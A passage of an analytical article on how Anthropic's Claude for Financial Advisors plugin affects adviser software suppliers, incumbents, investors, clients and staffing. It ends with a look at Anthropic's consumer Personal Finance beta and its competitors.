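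These suppliers charge a flat fee but pay by the token, so their heaviest users earn them the least. If advisers begin to expect long tasks that run across several programs, a supplier has to raise its price, limit usage or accept a smaller profit. Anthropic doesn't face this choice on the Enterprise plan, where heavy users pay more.

But Anthropic also needs these companies. Without Zocks's notes and MoneyGuide's projections, Claude would have little to put in a meeting brief. A supplier could later offer less through its connector or charge for access. It can also support Anthropic's rivals, as Zocks does with ChatGPT. Jump's relationship with Anthropic is especially mixed, since it depends on outside models, competes with the plugin's meeting skills and has written skills for Claude.

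This suggests that a supplier's safety depends on the data it holds. Orion and Black Diamond keep years of account history that a firm can't easily recreate. If advisers read that history through Claude, they may open Orion less often, and Orion may find it harder to sell them extra features. But they still need its data. A product that only turns a transcript into an email is much easier to replace with a skill file. Most notetakers fall in between, because their recordings become more valuable as they accumulate.

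The CRM companies were under pressure before Anthropic's launch. In April, *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2026), the monthly column on Kitces's website, reported that Wealthbox was adding AI agents that could answer questions about client data and act on it. Notetakers and newer CRMs built around AI were threatening to shrink Wealthbox's role, and the column said it might have a long way to go to catch up. Wealthbox also supplies a connector to Claude, which keeps its records useful to advisers who prefer to work in other software but also makes it easier for advisers to do without Wealthbox's own interface.

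Suppliers have mostly cooperated so far. Five more announced connectors in October, and no launch partner appears to have withdrawn. It isn't clear whether they are making money from the arrangement, and they may be cooperating only because they fear having the one program Claude can't connect to.

### How slowly advisers change software

Kitces and Henry-Moreland also make the best argument against a rapid upheaval. *Incumbents strike back against standalone AI tools* (InvestmentNews, 2026), which they first published on Kitces's website in July, reports that only about 3% to 5% of advisers intend to change their software in a given category each year. If 4% switched each year, a new product that won every adviser who switched would have about 18% of the market after five years. If it won a quarter of them, it would have about 5%.

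Established companies can use that time to copy the newcomer. Salesforce has added tools that summarise meetings, prepare the next briefing and suggest which clients need attention. RightCapital's Iris checks a client's data for gaps and inconsistencies, and YCharts, which sells investment research software, has an assistant that analyses portfolios and writes market commentary. A firm that already pays for these programs may see little reason to buy another, particularly when many specialist tools cost $99 a month or more.

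*RightCapital's AI document extraction is the latest 'incumbent' AI tool* (Henry-Moreland, 2026) describes a thin line between a product that can survive by itself and a feature that belongs inside a program advisers already own. Anthropic's skills raise the question of which side of that line a tool falls on, for both new and old suppliers. Reading a client's brokerage statement, for example, could be a separate product, a feature of RightCapital or a request to Claude.

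Suppliers can take less comfort from the 3% to 5% figure when they compete with Claude than with an ordinary competitor, because a firm can add the plugin without replacing anything. Notetakers spread quickly for much the same reason, since they had no established product to displace. *AI notetakers roll out new capabilities to defend through expansion* (Kitces and Henry-Moreland, 2026) calls them arguably the fastest-growing new category ever in adviser software. Notetaker suppliers are now adding features to defend their position. Jump is building account opening, and Zocks is building a way to ask questions about clients.

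Flat prices also give suppliers some protection, because an office manager can budget for a fixed fee. A small firm may care more about that than about which product writes the better agenda.

Over the next year or two, firms will therefore most likely add Claude and keep their main systems. The smaller tools are at risk later, when their contracts come up for renewal and firms could decide not to pay two companies to write the same follow-up email. Renewal rates in 2027 would be better evidence of this than suppliers' statements at conferences.

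### What investors feared in February

Investors had already reacted to AI in this market seven months before the launch. On 10 February 2026, Altruist, a young custodian that competes with Schwab, released an AI tax planning tool. Shares in LPL, Schwab and Raymond James fell roughly 7% to 9% that day. The tool was part of Hazel, which Henry-Moreland and Kitces classify as a layer over another company's model.

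The three companies had not reported losing clients to it. Investors were guessing that if software could do in minutes what clients pay an adviser for, fees would drop and the companies that serve advisers would earn less. They were also worried about AI's effect on many other industries, so it's hard to say how much of the fall came from concern about tax planning.

Two weeks later LPL was working with Anthropic, as InvestmentNews reported, and in September Schwab became a launch partner. Both companies' shares had fallen on fears of AI, and both were now helping to bring it to advisers. This doesn't prove the investors wrong, since a company can adopt a technology and still have to lower its prices because of it. Share prices since then are also a poor test of those fears, because interest rates and the stock market affect these companies' profits far more than one plugin does.

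### What clients think of AI in advice

Surveys usually ask whether people would take financial advice from AI, not whether they mind their adviser using it. *Retirement Savers and AI Advice*, from Georgetown University's Center for Retirement Initiatives, uses the FINRA Foundation's 2024 national study, which surveyed more than 25,000 adults. Among people saving for retirement, those with jobs were more interested in AI advice, and those with employer plans were more interested than those with other plans, such as IRAs. Interested savers also tended to take more financial risk. An adviser's clients may therefore be less interested if they are mostly cautious retirees with IRAs.

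Brown reports in *Anthropic's latest AI plug in could 'trigger golden age of digital advice'* that Ian McKenna, founder of the Financial Technology Research Centre in the UK, thought Anthropic's February plugin could begin a "golden age of digital advice". In response to the plugin, McKenna also said consumer research showed that the public wants advice with human support. The article doesn't give a sample for that research, so it is weaker evidence than the FINRA Foundation's study.

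Nobody appears to have surveyed clients of firms that use Claude for Financial Advisors about whether they accept its use or want to be told about it. A firm can survey its own clients, and it helps to ask about each use separately, because a client may be happy for Claude to draft an agenda but not to read a divorce settlement. If 50 clients reply and ten object, the estimated objection rate is 20%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The error could be larger, because clients who dislike the idea may be more likely to reply, or may say nothing and leave.

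### Who benefits from the saved time

Suppose an adviser has 100 client households with $1 million each, charges 1% a year and saves 100 hours a year with Claude. The adviser values an hour at $150 and spends about 20 hours a year on each household. The table leaves out Claude's subscription cost.

| What the adviser does with the 100 hours | What each current client gets | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|
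| Cuts fees by the value of the time | $150 off a fee of $10,000 | No extra income |
| Spends more time with clients | One more hour a year | No extra income, though fewer clients may leave |
| Takes on five similar households | Nothing | $50,000 a year in extra fees |

Clients are unlikely to see lower fees soon. Passing on the full saving would reduce the charge from 1% to 0.985%, which few clients would notice, and a fee based on portfolio size doesn't fall when the work gets faster. Competition could lower fees if many firms save time and some advertise lower prices, but that would probably take years.

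New clients bring in the most money, so firms have a good reason to choose growth. But the households they want most resemble their current clients. InvestmentNews' *401(k) participants seek advice, but few turn to financial advisors* reports that 40% of people in 401(k) plans with $500,000 to $2 million to invest have no adviser. A firm could spend its spare hours on these people and never take on a worker with $20,000 saved. More people would get advice, as Anthropic predicts, but not those who find it hardest to afford.

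An extra hour of contact may be worth more to a current client than $150, especially in a year when somebody retires or dies. To find out how the firm used the time it saved, a client can ask the adviser how many households per adviser the firm served last year and how many it serves now.

Some firms will use the saving to employ fewer assistants. Rocco's view that the tool won't replace advisers doesn't cover the people who prepare their meetings. Preparing meetings is also how many trainees learn to read a financial plan, so a firm that stops hiring trainees may struggle to find successors when its older advisers retire.

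### Anthropic's own service for consumers

Four days after the adviser launch, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Next Claude Feature Could Reach Into Your Bank Account* that references to "Claude Money" had appeared in Anthropic's iPhone app. Anthropic had not yet announced the feature. It released a test version on 5 November as Personal Finance, for US subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans.

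A subscriber can link up to 16 banks through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. Claude can then read balances and up to 24 months of transactions, categorize spending, and point out duplicate charges or rising bills. It can't move money. It also can't see investment holdings, trades, interest rates or loan terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic says it isn't meant to give investment advice. Someone near retirement can't use it to review an IRA or judge a mortgage rate (Ehsan, *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts*, 2026).

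For now, the feature competes more with budgeting apps than with advisers, and it could help an adviser. If a couple's retirement plan assumes they spend $7,500 a month and their linked accounts show $9,000, the plan understates their spending by $18,000 a year. The couple would have to tell the adviser, because the feature isn't available on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans.

Consumer tools may also attract different people from those who hire advisers. When Origin launched an "AI financial advisor" in 2025 for $99 a year after a $1 first year, *Latest News in Financial #AdvisorTech* (2025) judged it unlikely to threaten human advisers, since its typical customers wouldn't have hired one anyway. Plaid's figures suggest another new audience. Ehsan reports that nearly two thirds of the US users who linked accounts to AI assistants through Plaid had never used a personal finance app that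 runs on Plaid. However, Plaid earns money from these connections, and the figure doesn't show how many of the users already had an adviser.

This could change quickly. OpenAI has offered account linking in ChatGPT since May, and Google's Gemini can also analyse spending, according to *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026). If one of them adds investment holdings, the others will probably follow, and a client could then check an adviser's recommendation the same evening.

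Anthropic says it is exploring work with licensed professionals and regulated financial firms, but it has given no timetable. It could refer Personal Finance users to human advisers, which would help people who don't know where to get advice. It could also work with a large firm that offers cheap advice directly through Claude. Advisers who now pay for the plugin would then compete with a service that runs on the same model.
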